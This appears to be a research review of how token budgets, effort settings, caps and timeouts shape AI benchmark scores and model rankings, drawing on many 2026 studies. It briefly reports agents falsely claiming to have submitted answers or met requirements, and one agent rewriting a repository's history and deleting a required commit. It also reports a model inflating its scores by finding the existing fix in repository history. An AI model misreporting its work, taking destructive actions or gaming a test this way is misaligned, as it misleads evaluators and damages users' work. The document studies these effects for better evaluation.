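These results may reflect more than the larger token budget, because the models could also submit several answers and, in some runs, were told whether each one was correct. McFadyen and colleagues found that scores rose between the first answer and the best one by 6.4 points on FrontierMath, 10.4 on Terminal-Bench, 14.2 on HealthBench, 14.4 on SWE-Bench Pro and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the rise was 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. A model that learns its answer is wrong can rule that answer out, which it might never have done by thinking for longer.

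The models could resubmit at the lower budget too, but a larger budget leaves room for more submissions, so the results without feedback are the fairer test of the gains from larger budgets. On FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, the gain was about the same with and without feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, it was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. Feedback significantly raised the chance of eventual success on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, and had no significant effect on the other three benchmarks.

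Even without feedback, the scoring was generous, because an attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, including one that the model later abandoned. A user would have to know which answer to use, so McFadyen and colleagues rescored these attempts by the first answer alone and by the last answer alone. Success rates fell on most benchmarks, and they fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept their correct answers. The comparisons of one long attempt with several short ones gave the same results under all three scoring rules.

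Choosing among answers can waste much of what the extra computation produces. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, gave five low-cost models up to two or four times the output allowance of a single answer, and counted the tokens spent on choosing against that allowance. They split the success rate into two factors:

P(correct submission) = P(at least one candidate is correct) × P(the model submits a correct one, given that it has one)

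In a test by Yang and colleagues, five models each wrote three programs for each of 100 programming tasks and then chose one to submit. On average, they scored 8.6 points lower than with a single attempt. The loss came from the choosing step. GLM-5, for example, wrote at least one correct program for 88 tasks but submitted a correct one for only 55, mostly because that step returned no usable choice. When the researchers kept the first available program in such cases, the average loss became a gain of 3.6 points. When they instead chose the program that passed the most of the examples supplied with the task, the gain was 6.8 points.

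In mathematics, where the models had no examples to check against, generating three candidate answers and choosing one added 4.0 points (95% interval 0.3 to 7.7). None of the methods raised the average score on agent tasks. On tasks that use several apps, having the model draft several plans and carry out one lowered the average by more than 4 points. Many of these runs failed before the model carried out any plan (159 of 160 for MiniMax M2.5 in one version), so they are weak evidence of how well such planning could work.

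Yang and colleagues' results support the objection to counting a problem as solved whenever any candidate answer is correct, because a correct answer is of no use if nobody can pick it out. They don't show that a longer single attempt is useless, because single attempts already had an allowance of 131,072 output tokens in mathematics and programming, and the extra tokens were used for more candidates, judging and criticism.

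The objection is therefore strongest for Humanity's Last Exam, where nearly half of the gain from a larger budget disappears without feedback. It is weakest for software, since a programmer can also run the tests, see them fail and try again. McFadyen and colleagues consider feedback realistic when a similar check exists outside the evaluation. There are no results without feedback for the cybersecurity benchmarks.

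### One long attempt or several short ones

McFadyen and colleagues compared a single attempt that could use the whole budget with ten attempts that each had a tenth of it, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total budget at which ten attempts pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |
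| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

Fresh attempts help a lot on questions that a model can answer in one go, even when the budget is small. In the other three benchmarks, the model works step by step in an environment that keeps its changes, and ten attempts score higher only near the cap, when each has enough tokens to make progress. Splitting a small budget into many attempts can therefore make a model look worse on long tasks.

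The advantage of ten short attempts over one long one was smaller for newer models on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved fewer problems in ten short attempts than in one long one. The comparison favours the short attempts because it assumes someone can tell which one succeeded.

Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, looked for the point at which a fresh start becomes more useful than carrying on. They used 14 tasks where answers are better or worse rather than right or wrong, such as making a program run as fast as possible. Four agents, including Claude Code and Codex, worked in sessions of up to 100 million tokens, and every submission received a score. The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

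Independent attempts are a natural standard for comparison. Suppose one team makes n attempts at a task and another makes m, all equally good on average. Each attempt is equally likely to be the best, so the odds that the best one belongs to the first team are n to m. The first team's Elo lead is therefore 400 × log₁₀(n/m) points. Ten times as many tokens allow ten times as many attempts, so making more independent attempts gains exactly 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, whatever the task.

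All four agents kept improving up to 100 million tokens. At smaller budgets, several gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so they were building on their earlier work. The rate then declined, and in the combined results it was below 400 for all four agents by the largest budgets. From that point, starting a new session would have gained more than continuing the old one.

Liu and colleagues used this point to decide how to divide 100 million tokens into sessions on a shape-packing puzzle. Three sessions scored 264 Elo points higher than one long session and 355 points higher than ten short ones, which correspond to winning about 82% and 89% of comparisons. Testing a model with one very long attempt or many very short ones can therefore understate what it could do with the same number of tokens.

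### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI first reported the effect of large budgets in March, in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. AISI and the security company Irregular each tested models on their own private cybersecurity tasks, AISI with up to 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular with up to 1,000 turns. In AISI's tests, the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks at least once with 10 to 50 million tokens but never with fewer than 10 million.

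If success rates grow logarithmically, with each doubling of the token budget adding 5 percentage points, going from 40% to 60% takes four doublings, or 16 times as many tokens. Even with a cap of 50 million tokens, AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average, and none cost more than $60. The expense comes from running many tasks several times each. AISI cautions that it had too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely, and that it couldn't fully separate the effect of the model from that of the harness.

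A likely reason for the late successes is that some tasks simply take more work. In July, AISI compared the time a skilled person would need for a task with the smallest number of tokens any agent had used to solve it. The comparison covered 211 software tasks from METR and 78 capture-the-flag tasks. The relationship was a power law:

tokens needed = c × (human time)^α

The constant c depends on the kind of task, and AISI puts the exponent α between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 times as many tokens if α is 0.7, and twice as many if α is 1.

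The Last Ones represents 20 hours of expert work and needs at least 30 million tokens, which gives a rough rate of 1.5 million tokens per hour of human work. At that rate, and with α equal to 1, a ten-minute task needs 250,000 tokens, a one-hour task needs 1.5 million and a ten-hour task needs 15 million. A cap of 2.5 million tokens is ten times what the ten-minute task needs and somewhat more than the one-hour task needs, but it makes the ten-hour task impossible. A fixed cap therefore rules out the longest tasks first, and a reader who sees only the scores might conclude that the model can't handle long tasks.

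In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research explains why this pattern is to be expected. A large program takes more tokens to write than a small one, however good the programmer, which is different from spending more tokens on the same task to raise the chance of success. Redwood Research conjectures that, for each model, the computation needed rises in proportion to the size of the task up to some length, beyond which each further gain takes much more computation.

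The power law is only a loose guide for any single task. It describes only tasks that some agent solved, and AISI notes large variation around the trend. AISI's rounded token estimates also don't match its exponent. AISI gives thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for a one-hour task, but with α at 1 or below, a task 60 times as long should need at most 60 times as many tokens. The estimates may be very approximate, or the exponent may instead describe human time as a function of tokens. AISI says the full analysis is still to come.

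Newer models can also need far fewer tokens than the trend predicts. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, GPT-5.5 had a 100% success rate on five of the six cybersecurity tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. At 1.5 million tokens per hour, an eight-hour task would need 12 million. GPT-5.5 solved the sixth task only when the cap was removed, and it then succeeded on every attempt.

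### How the budget changes time horizons

AISI summarises such results as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In cybersecurity, it normally measures the 80% horizon with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI explained in May that it keeps the cap low so that results stay comparable over time, and because without the cap the best models succeed too often for anyone to calculate a horizon from the existing tasks. The low cap also means that the horizon understates what the models can do.

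The July study estimated how much a larger token budget increases a model's time horizon. One recent model had an 80% horizon of about 40 minutes with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with a cap of 50 million. At the frontier, the estimate rose from about 2 hours to about 14 hours.

The token budget in this comparison grew twentyfold, while the frontier horizon grew about sevenfold. If tokens were the only obstacle, and the tokens a task needs rose in proportion to the time it takes a human, the horizon would also have grown twentyfold. The smaller rise suggests that models also fail long tasks for reasons that more tokens don't fix, such as taking a wrong approach.

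The budget also affects how fast AI appears to progress. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. In February, AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the lower cap. A trend 60% steeper than that would mean a doubling about every 2.9 months. A low cap flattens the trend because it lowers the measured horizon most for models that could complete the longest tasks, and these are usually the newest.

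The long horizons are much less certain than the short ones. In May, the suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and few of them had measured human times. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task AISI tested, unless it has since added longer ones.

Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly changed across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily with human time outside that range. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A sevenfold rise in a horizon doesn't mean that a model has become seven times more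 capable in general.

### Diminishing returns and uneven progress

Average scores can keep rising after most models have stopped improving. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scored agents at regular checkpoints while they worked for hours on each of 71 research and engineering tasks. The average score across ten task categories rose from 38.3 early in the runs to 44.9 at the end. Over the same period, the share of models that improved on a given task fell from 83% to 48%, so a smaller group of models produced the later gains.

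Zheng and colleagues then designed a rule that stops a run when the expected improvement no longer justifies its cost. Applied to the recorded runs, it would have saved about a third of the running time and lowered scores by 2.4% on one benchmark and 3.3% on the other. Someone paying for the work might accept that loss, but an evaluator trying to find the most a model can do would not, because a rare success on a hard task may come in the last third of a run.

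AISI and Irregular calculated the cost per success at different token budgets by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. The cost per success is high at very small budgets because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is therefore smaller than the budget needed to find the hardest tasks a model can solve.

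*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared benchmark scores and token use for models from successive half-year periods. Additional tokens brought diminishing returns in every period. Scores generally peaked at higher token counts in later periods, so newer models could use larger budgets, but the gain per additional token didn't consistently rise or fall from one period to the next. This is weaker evidence than the AISI studies because the points on each curve come from different models rather than from one model at several budgets.

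AISI says that newer models gain more from additional computation than older ones, but McFadyen and colleagues found this on only some benchmarks. Newer models gained more per tenfold increase in computation on the capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, but the pattern was weak or absent on SWE-Bench Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. Newer models improved mostly by solving more tasks and solving them more reliably. Reductions in token use were less consistent but sometimes large. Using a statistical model, McFadyen and colleagues estimated that on capture-the-flag tasks a model could solve at all, the newest model needed about a quarter of the output tokens that the oldest did.

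AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. It has not yet published the analysis behind this figure, and chance could account for part of it. If two models each have a 60% chance of solving a task and each make five attempts, the newer one will score lower about 37% of the time. Testers need more than five attempts per task to tell whether a newer model is really worse at it.

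## Comparisons of reasoning-effort settings

A low-effort run usually ends in a finished answer, so any loss in performance appears as wrong answers rather than unfinished attempts. A tester has to run the same tasks at a higher setting to find out whether the lower one reduced the model's performance.

### How effort settings and caps work

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways developers build effort settings. OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss to follow an effort keyword in its instructions. Kimi K3's developers penalised the model during training when it exceeded a token budget for a problem, and Inkling's developers trained it with a numerical effort value and a penalty per token. With Qwen3, software interrupts the reasoning when a budget runs out. "High" on one model therefore has no fixed relation to "high" on another. Sun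 and colleagues add that training a model to follow effort settings mostly rewards a certain length, and does not guarantee that a higher setting does at least as well as a lower one on every task.

Some models treat differently named effort settings as the same level. According to *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that work with company data, Kimi K3 treats medium effort as high, GLM 5.3 Flash treats both low and medium as high, and Gemini 3.8 Flash treats extra-high as high. A tester who sets all three to medium therefore runs two of them at high effort.

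Anthropic's fast mode, by contrast, removes no reasoning, so it should affect a score only under a wall-clock limit.

A tester can also cap only the reasoning, which leaves the model room to answer. A hard cap on all output can cut the model off before it gives one. Vitabile, Buffa and colleagues (2026), in *MedPsy*, capped the reasoning of small medical models that they had developed at the company Tether. When a model reached its cap, the software inserted "Thinking budget exceeded. Please stop thinking and answer now." The model then answered using the reasoning it had done so far.

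### One model at several effort levels

The clearest comparison on current models comes from *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026), which asked agents to measure how well a material conducts and stores heat. The agent heats a simulated sample, fits a heat-flow simulator to the temperatures and may design four more experiments. In 38 of the tasks, the simulator lacks some of the real physics, such as a glued joint inside the sample, so a fit can look good and still give the wrong values.

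The agent reports each value with a range that it is 95% sure contains the truth. Coverage is the share of ranges that do contain it, so an agent that judges its own uncertainty well should reach about 95%. An agent could also reach high coverage with uselessly wide ranges, so Weston and colleagues used a second measure. For a range from l to u on a logarithmic scale (base 10), it is:

interval score = (u − l) + 40 × (distance by which the range misses the truth)

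Lower scores are better. If the true conductivity is 0.70, a range of 0.68 to 0.72 scores 0.025. A range of 1.15 to 1.25 is about as narrow but scores 8.66 because it misses the true value.

The table gives the results for three models on the 38 tasks. Token counts are medians, and they cover output only.

| Model and effort | Coverage | Interval score compared with default | Output tokens | Cost per attempt |
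|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium (default) | 62% | – | 3,500 | $0.14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high | 76% | 2.9 times better | 5,100 | $0.28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra-high | 97% | 28 times better | 47,200 | $1.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 93% | 23 times better | 75,700 | $2.96 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, low | 80% | 12 times worse | 2,800 | $0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, medium | 85% | 5.5 times worse | 4,100 | $0.35 |
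| Claude Fable 5.2, default | 99% | – | 20,800 | $1.56 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 98% | 1.4 times worse | 98,300 | $5.55 |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 94% | – | 3,300 | $1.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 100% | 2.1 times better | 19,200 | $3.10 |

Opus 5.5 can do much more on these tasks than its results at the default setting show. Most of the improvement comes between high and extra-high effort, where its output grows about ninefold. Opus named the missing physics in 35% of attempts at medium effort, 65% at high and 92% at extra-high. Its interval scores also improved on control tasks where the simulator had no flaw, so wider ranges alone don't explain its higher coverage.

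The token budget caused most of the dip at max. Weston and colleagues allowed 600,000 input tokens per attempt, and long reasoning uses these up quickly because the model re-reads it at every turn. Of the 198 attempts that Opus made at max across a wider set of tasks, 33 reached the limit and never submitted an answer. In 16 of those 33, the model wrote that it had submitted one. When Weston and colleagues re-ran the 33 attempts with twice the budget, 22 ended in a submission, and coverage on the flawed-simulator tasks rose to 99%.

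Fable 5.2 reached the same token limit in 60 of its 66 attempts at max effort, so its slightly worse score there is weak evidence that extra reasoning hurt its performance. Raising the effort setting without raising the token budget can lower a score simply because more attempts run out of tokens.

Longer reasoning didn't help every model. Switching thinking on made Gemma 4 31B write about ten times as much but didn't detectably change its score. Qwen3.8-27B wrote a median of 70,000 tokens at its default setting, nearly as many as Opus at max, but its coverage was only 38%. More tokens helped the models that could use them to recognise and work around a bad simulator. All this evidence comes from one laboratory problem, and several settings had only one attempt per task.

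### How settings can reverse a ranking

The ranking of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra depends on the reasoning-effort settings used. When both run at their defaults, Fable's interval score is 1.9 times better than Astra's. With Astra still at its default, Fable's score is 3.0 times worse than Astra's at medium effort and 6.5 times worse at low.

Comparing the models at their default settings favours Fable because it writes about six times as many tokens as Astra. At low and medium effort, Fable writes roughly as many tokens as Astra does by default, and Astra is more accurate. With Fable at its default and Astra at max, each writes about 20,000 tokens, and Weston and colleagues could not detect a difference in accuracy.

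Matching the models on cost gives different pairs again. Fable at medium effort costs about a third as much as Astra at its default effort, although the two write similar amounts. About 80% of Astra's bill was for storing text that the model had already processed. Amazon's platform, which the study used, charges for this storage, but OpenAI's own service doesn't.

Opus 5.5's position also depends on the settings. With both models at their default settings, it is far behind Astra. Its score at max is statistically indistinguishable from Astra's score at default, though the uncertainty is wide enough that Astra could still be 1.3 times better. When both run at max, Astra leads by a factor of 1.9.

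Effort settings can also change the size of the gap between two models without changing which one scores higher. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested whether models could identify the sense in which a sentence uses a word. Higher effort raised GPT-5.5 from 95.0% to 95.6% and the much weaker GPT-5 Nano from 77.0% to 84.3%, so the gap shrank from 18.0 points to 11.3. The study's main ranking shows each model at its best setting, but some models offer four settings and most offer one. According to the study, a gap in such a ranking can reflect effort as well as capability.

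### Agent tasks where higher effort does not help

In agent tasks, the gains from higher reasoning effort vary widely between models. On *Argo-Bench*, the GPT-6 and Claude models with several effort levels improved at every step, and going from high to extra-high added between 1.9 and 11.5 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 18.3 at low effort, 26.9 at medium and 26.2 at high. Qwen 3.8 Max scored 21.1, 26.3 and 24.4 at the same levels. Qwen's score may have declined because its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, is shorter than the other models'. Longer reasoning fills the window sooner, and all 65 runs that filled it were Qwen's.

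Sun and colleagues ran eight models on four benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Bench Pro, and compared results on individual tasks as well as averages. They found that a model often fails at higher effort on tasks it solved at lower effort. When they raised GPT-5.6 Sol from high to extra-high effort on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89.

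This is weak evidence that higher effort does harm. The model attempted each task only once per setting, and success on a single attempt is partly luck. If effort made no difference, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur about 58% of the time. Sun and colleagues also analysed four runs per task on another software benchmark, where such reversals were about as common as expected by chance. Still, the extra effort brought no visible benefit to GPT-5.6 Sol on these tasks.

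Sun and colleagues also cite the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a comparison of agents by Kapoor and colleagues, in which higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs. This is stronger evidence than one pair of scores, but it doesn't show how large the losses were, and small ones could again be due to chance.

Some failures can be traced to the extra work done at higher effort. In one Terminal-Bench task, GLM-5.2 had to clean up a code repository. At maximum effort it checked its work more, but it also rewrote the repository's history and removed a commit (a saved change) that the test required. It passed at a lower setting. In another task, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting reported that its output met a numerical requirement, but the output failed the test for that requirement.

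Higher effort can also raise a score without improving problem-solving. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, the repository's history can contain the correct repair. GPT-5.6 Sol looked at that repair in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at extra-high fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. All eight models scored lower on the corrected version at their highest effort setting. Part of the apparent gain from effort on this benchmark may therefore reflect a more thorough search for the existing repair.

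Sun and colleagues suggest starting every task at the lowest effort and moving to the highest only if a check shows the attempt failed. Compared with always using the highest setting, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on Terminal-Bench from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4%. The stepped method allows two attempts and an outside check, while the fixed setting allows one attempt, so the comparison isn't equal. The result suggests that the method is a cheaper way to get work done where such a check exists, but not that the model is more capable at low effort.

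### Cutting a model off in the middle of its reasoning

A token cap can lower a model's score far more than a low reasoning-effort setting. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) tested 53 models on 14 simple operations, such as adding, sorting and finding an average, and also capped some models at 1,024 output tokens. In *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis (2026) tested open models that answer questions about images. They stopped the reasoning at 300 tokens instead of 1,024 and, if no answer had appeared, sent a second prompt asking for one.

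The table compares these results with those of Vitabile and colleagues on seven sets of multiple-choice medical questions.

| Model | Task | Cap in tokens | Score with the longer limit | Score with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | simple arithmetic | 1,024 | 72.2% | 53.5% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | simple arithmetic | 1,024 | 69.5% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | visual mathematics | 300 | 71.6% | 60.2% |
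| Qwen3-VL-4B | spatial questions about images | 300 | 69.8% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | medical questions | 300 | 63.2% | 59.5% |
| MedPsy-4B | medical questions | 300 | 70.5% | 68.1% |

Simple arithmetic doesn't need 1,024 tokens. The ordinary Phi-4 scored 78.9% with an average of 379. Phi-4-reasoning, which its developers trained to reason at length, averaged 6,066 tokens without the 1,024-token cap and 1,013 with it, so nearly every attempt must have reached the limit or come close. The cap therefore cut off long responses that the arithmetic didn't require. On one division problem, Phi-4 wrote 47 tokens, while Phi-4-reasoning wrote 1,456 because it checked the result three times.

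A model that reasons at length usually reaches its answer late. Sammani and colleagues had another model judge, sentence by sentence, when the reasoning about an image contained enough information to answer the question. On average, this happened about three quarters of the way through. If the same were true of 6,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer would become clear after about 4,500 tokens, and a 1,024-token cap would cut the reasoning off before then. Reasoning that took only 400 tokens would fit under the same cap.

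Training for brevity changes where that point comes. When Vitabile and colleagues trained MedPsy-4B from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, they rewarded correct answers and subtracted a penalty for long responses. For a response of L tokens, the penalty was:

penalty = max(0, (L − 2,048) / 2,048), up to a limit of 4,096 tokens

During MedPsy-4B's training, a correct answer with reasoning earned 1 point before a length penalty, which cut the reward to half a point at 3,072 tokens and to zero at 4,096. After training, MedPsy-4B averaged 909 tokens per response, compared with 2,953 for the model it started from.

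When reasoning was capped at 300 tokens, 68% of MedPsy-4B's attempts and 99% of Qwen3-4B-Thinking's reached the cap. At 1,500 tokens, 1.3% and 53.6% did. With the 1,500-token cap, MedPsy-4B was within 0.2 points of its uncapped score, while Qwen3-4B-Thinking was 1.1 points below its own.

Even so, Qwen3-4B-Thinking lost only 3.7 points at 300 tokens, far less than the 18.8 points that Phi-4-reasoning lost at 1,024. One likely reason is the instruction to answer. Qwen's final answers grew from an average of 451 tokens to 677 under the tightest cap, and Vitabile and colleagues suspect that some of the reasoning moved into the answer. The questions also differ, since a multiple-choice question about medicine may depend more on recall than on a chain of calculations, and a model that has to guess will sometimes be right. Because the models, tasks and caps all differ, these results can't show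 how much the instruction helped.

A model asked for low effort can organise a short answer from the start. In the heat-flow tasks, Fable 5.2 at low effort submitted an answer every time and reached 80% coverage with a median of 2,800 tokens. Directly measuring how low effort differs from cutting off a high-effort run would require capping high-effort runs at the length of low-effort runs on the same tasks, which none of these studies did.

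Tight caps also distort the scores of much larger and newer models. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) tested several on the American mathematics competition AIME with about 2,000 tokens per problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 10% and averaged 2,020 tokens. Kimi K2 solved none and averaged 2,048, which suggests that every attempt reached the cap. If so, the result can't be used to judge Kimi K2's mathematical ability, because its score without the cap could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

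Zeng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to reason more briefly, and it solved 30% of the AIME problems using an average of 1,945 tokens. They present this as a win at a matched budget, but only the average token counts match, because their models could write up to 8,192 tokens on a problem. Comparing the trained model with the original Qwen3 under the same cap is a fairer way to see what training for brevity achieves. The original solved 33.3% of the problems using an average of 7,737 tokens.

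### Tasks where longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Extra reasoning improves a model's performance on some tasks and worsens it on others. Sammani and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-32B scored 44.4% on a test of visual logic when it answered directly and 66.5% when they asked it to think step by step. On RealWorldQA, which tests spatial understanding of images, the same request lowered its score from 77.3% to 74.6%.

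Sammani and colleagues say the loss occurs because these models use the image most at the start of their reasoning and then rely increasingly on their own text. When the researchers removed the image from the model's memory after about 200 tokens, accuracy hardly changed. Because the model barely uses the image after that point, a mistake about the image can persist and lead to others. The largest effect was in Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which repeatedly revised its answers. It scored 10 points higher on RealWorldQA when the researchers stopped its reasoning at 300 tokens.

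The arithmetic results show a similar pattern, with Phi-4-reasoning using 16 times as many tokens as Phi-4 and scoring 6.7 points lower. However, the two models were trained differently, so the training may have caused the errors rather than the length. The inverse-scaling experiments by Gema and colleagues are better evidence because they varied the reasoning length of the same model. Gema and colleagues designed the tasks to bring out the problem, for example by padding simple counting questions with irrelevant details, so the results show that the harm can occur, but not how often it does in ordinary use.

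There is less evidence of such harm in newer models. Sammani and colleagues found that the loss on image questions was smaller for GPT-5.2 but still appeared in some cases. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Grok 4.3 fell only from 93.1% at low effort to 92.9% at high. Most of the larger declines in 2026 models have another possible explanation, such as a full context window, an exhausted token budget or chance. The gains from effort in the Claude 5.5 models are far too large to be due to chance, and Claude models also gained on *Argo-Bench*.

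### When a low setting costs nothing

Raising the effort setting can't improve a score much when the model already gets nearly everything right at low effort. OpenAI's o3 scored 97% at low, medium and high effort on simple arithmetic problems from Srivastava and colleagues. GPT-5.5 had five points left to gain on the word-sense test and gained 0.6. These tests were too easy to reveal a benefit from higher effort, so the results don't show how low effort would affect the same models on harder work.

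When a model can already solve a task at low effort, higher effort mainly raises the cost. Sun and colleagues compared costs on tasks that a model solved at every setting. On SWE-Bench Pro, running GPT-5.6 Sol on these tasks cost an average of $0.27 per task at low effort and $1.24 at extra-high. At extra-high, it made about twice as many model calls and re-read a longer history in each one.

Switching reasoning off can make a model more expensive to run. On a set of tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much with no reasoning. A model with reasoning off could therefore reach a limit on steps or total tokens sooner than one at low effort.

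Low effort is most likely to understate a model's capability when the task requires rejecting a plausible but wrong first answer, as in the heat-flow problem. It is least likely to matter for questions that depend on recall or on looking at an image. A tester can't confirm that a low setting is enough by trying only the next one up. Opus 5.5's coverage rose from 62% at medium to 76% at high, then to 97% at the next setting.

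## Studies of timeouts in agent benchmarks

Unlike a low effort setting, a wall-clock limit stops an agent even if it is only waiting for a busy server, a slow download or a program it has started.

### What a wall-clock limit counts

The length of an attempt is roughly:

time = output tokens / writing speed + tool time + overhead

Tool time includes installing software, compiling code and running tests. Overhead is the time the harness spends preparing the environment, passing text between the model and its tools, and summarising old text.

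Suppose two agents with the same model, plan and code attempt a task with a 15-minute limit. Each needs to write 40,000 tokens and run tools for five minutes. One agent's server produces 80 tokens a second, so it finishes in 500 + 300 = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. The other's produces 50 tokens a second, so it would need 800 + 300 = 1,100 seconds, or about 18 minutes, and it fails. The first agent would also have run out of time if it had spent another five minutes installing a large library.

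A harness can slow an agent down without making it worse at the task. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark of professional work in fields such as finance, radiology and animation, and ran GPT-5.5 on its 67 easiest tasks in several harnesses. In OpenClaw, the tasks took 48 hours in total (about 43 minutes each), and the mean score was 65.7. In ALE-Claw, a simplified version of OpenClaw, they took 20 hours (about 18 minutes each), and the mean score was 67.4. OpenClaw used only a third more tokens, so token use alone doesn't explain why it took more than twice as long. A 30-minute limit per task would probably have lowered OpenClaw's score much more than ALE-Claw's.

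A system can use fewer tokens than another and still take longer. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three open models answering on their own with the same models in three harnesses. On problems from the 2026 AIME mathematics competition, Qwen3.5-27B wrote 24.6% fewer output tokens in the OpenCode harness than on its own, but took 49.6% longer. A tight token limit would therefore tend to favour running the model in OpenCode, while a tight time limit would tend to favour running it on its own.

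### Timeouts on Terminal-Bench 2.1

The most detailed study of timeouts is *Benchmarks as Software* by Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), who audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, found faults in 28 of its 89 tasks and released a repaired version, 2.1. Task contributors had set time, memory and processor limits based on their own use, and some were too tight. Buchanan and colleagues raised those limits to at least 1.5 times what a known correct solution needed. In a task that involved cracking a compressed archive's password, they changed only the time and memory limits, and the average pass rate across agents rose from 75.0% to 86.7%.

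Version 2.1 gave only four tasks more time, so most of its time limits are the original ones. Under these limits, more than half of all failed attempts ended in a timeout. The share was 18% for agents in Google's Gemini CLI harness and 68% for agents in Anthropic's Claude Code.

These shares bound how much a longer time limit could raise an agent's score. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 attempts. If 68% of its 40 failures are timeouts, about 27 attempts were unfinished. Without the limit, its score could be between 60% and 87%. If 18% are timeouts, the range is 60% to 67%. The same calculation applies to attempts that hit a token cap.

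The difference between 18% and 68% isn't purely an effect of the harness, because each harness ran different models at different effort settings. The Claude models in Claude Code ran at high effort, while the Gemini models in Gemini CLI ran at their default settings, and more reasoning takes more time.

Timeouts were most common among the weakest agents. Qwen 3.5 9B, Gemma 4 31B, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, running in the benchmark's own harness, Terminus-2, timed out more often than they finished with a wrong answer.

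A timeout on Terminal-Bench doesn't always count as a failure. The tests examine the files and programs the agent leaves behind, and 11.8% of the timed-out attempts passed. These agents had already done the required work but were still checking it or hadn't recognised that it was complete.

Buchanan and colleagues excluded the roughly 27% of original attempts that ended in an infrastructure error, such as a crashed environment, an interruption at the model's provider or a timeout during set-up. This keeps these errors from counting against the agents, but it could distort the results if the errors are more common on demanding tasks.

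### Raising the time limit 32-fold

A longer limit could help agents that often time out, but testing whether it does requires new runs. Buchanan and colleagues therefore reran some of the agents with up to 32 times the original limit, or eight hours for a task that originally allowed 15 minutes. Agents could stop when they finished, so most did not need all this time.

The extra time removed most of the difference in scores between OpenAI's harness, Codex, and Terminus-2. At the original limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher in Codex, or about 18 of the 89 tasks. With 32 times the limit, that gap closed almost completely, and the gap for GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to 5. The models ran at extra-high effort in both harnesses, so effort settings don't explain the original gaps.

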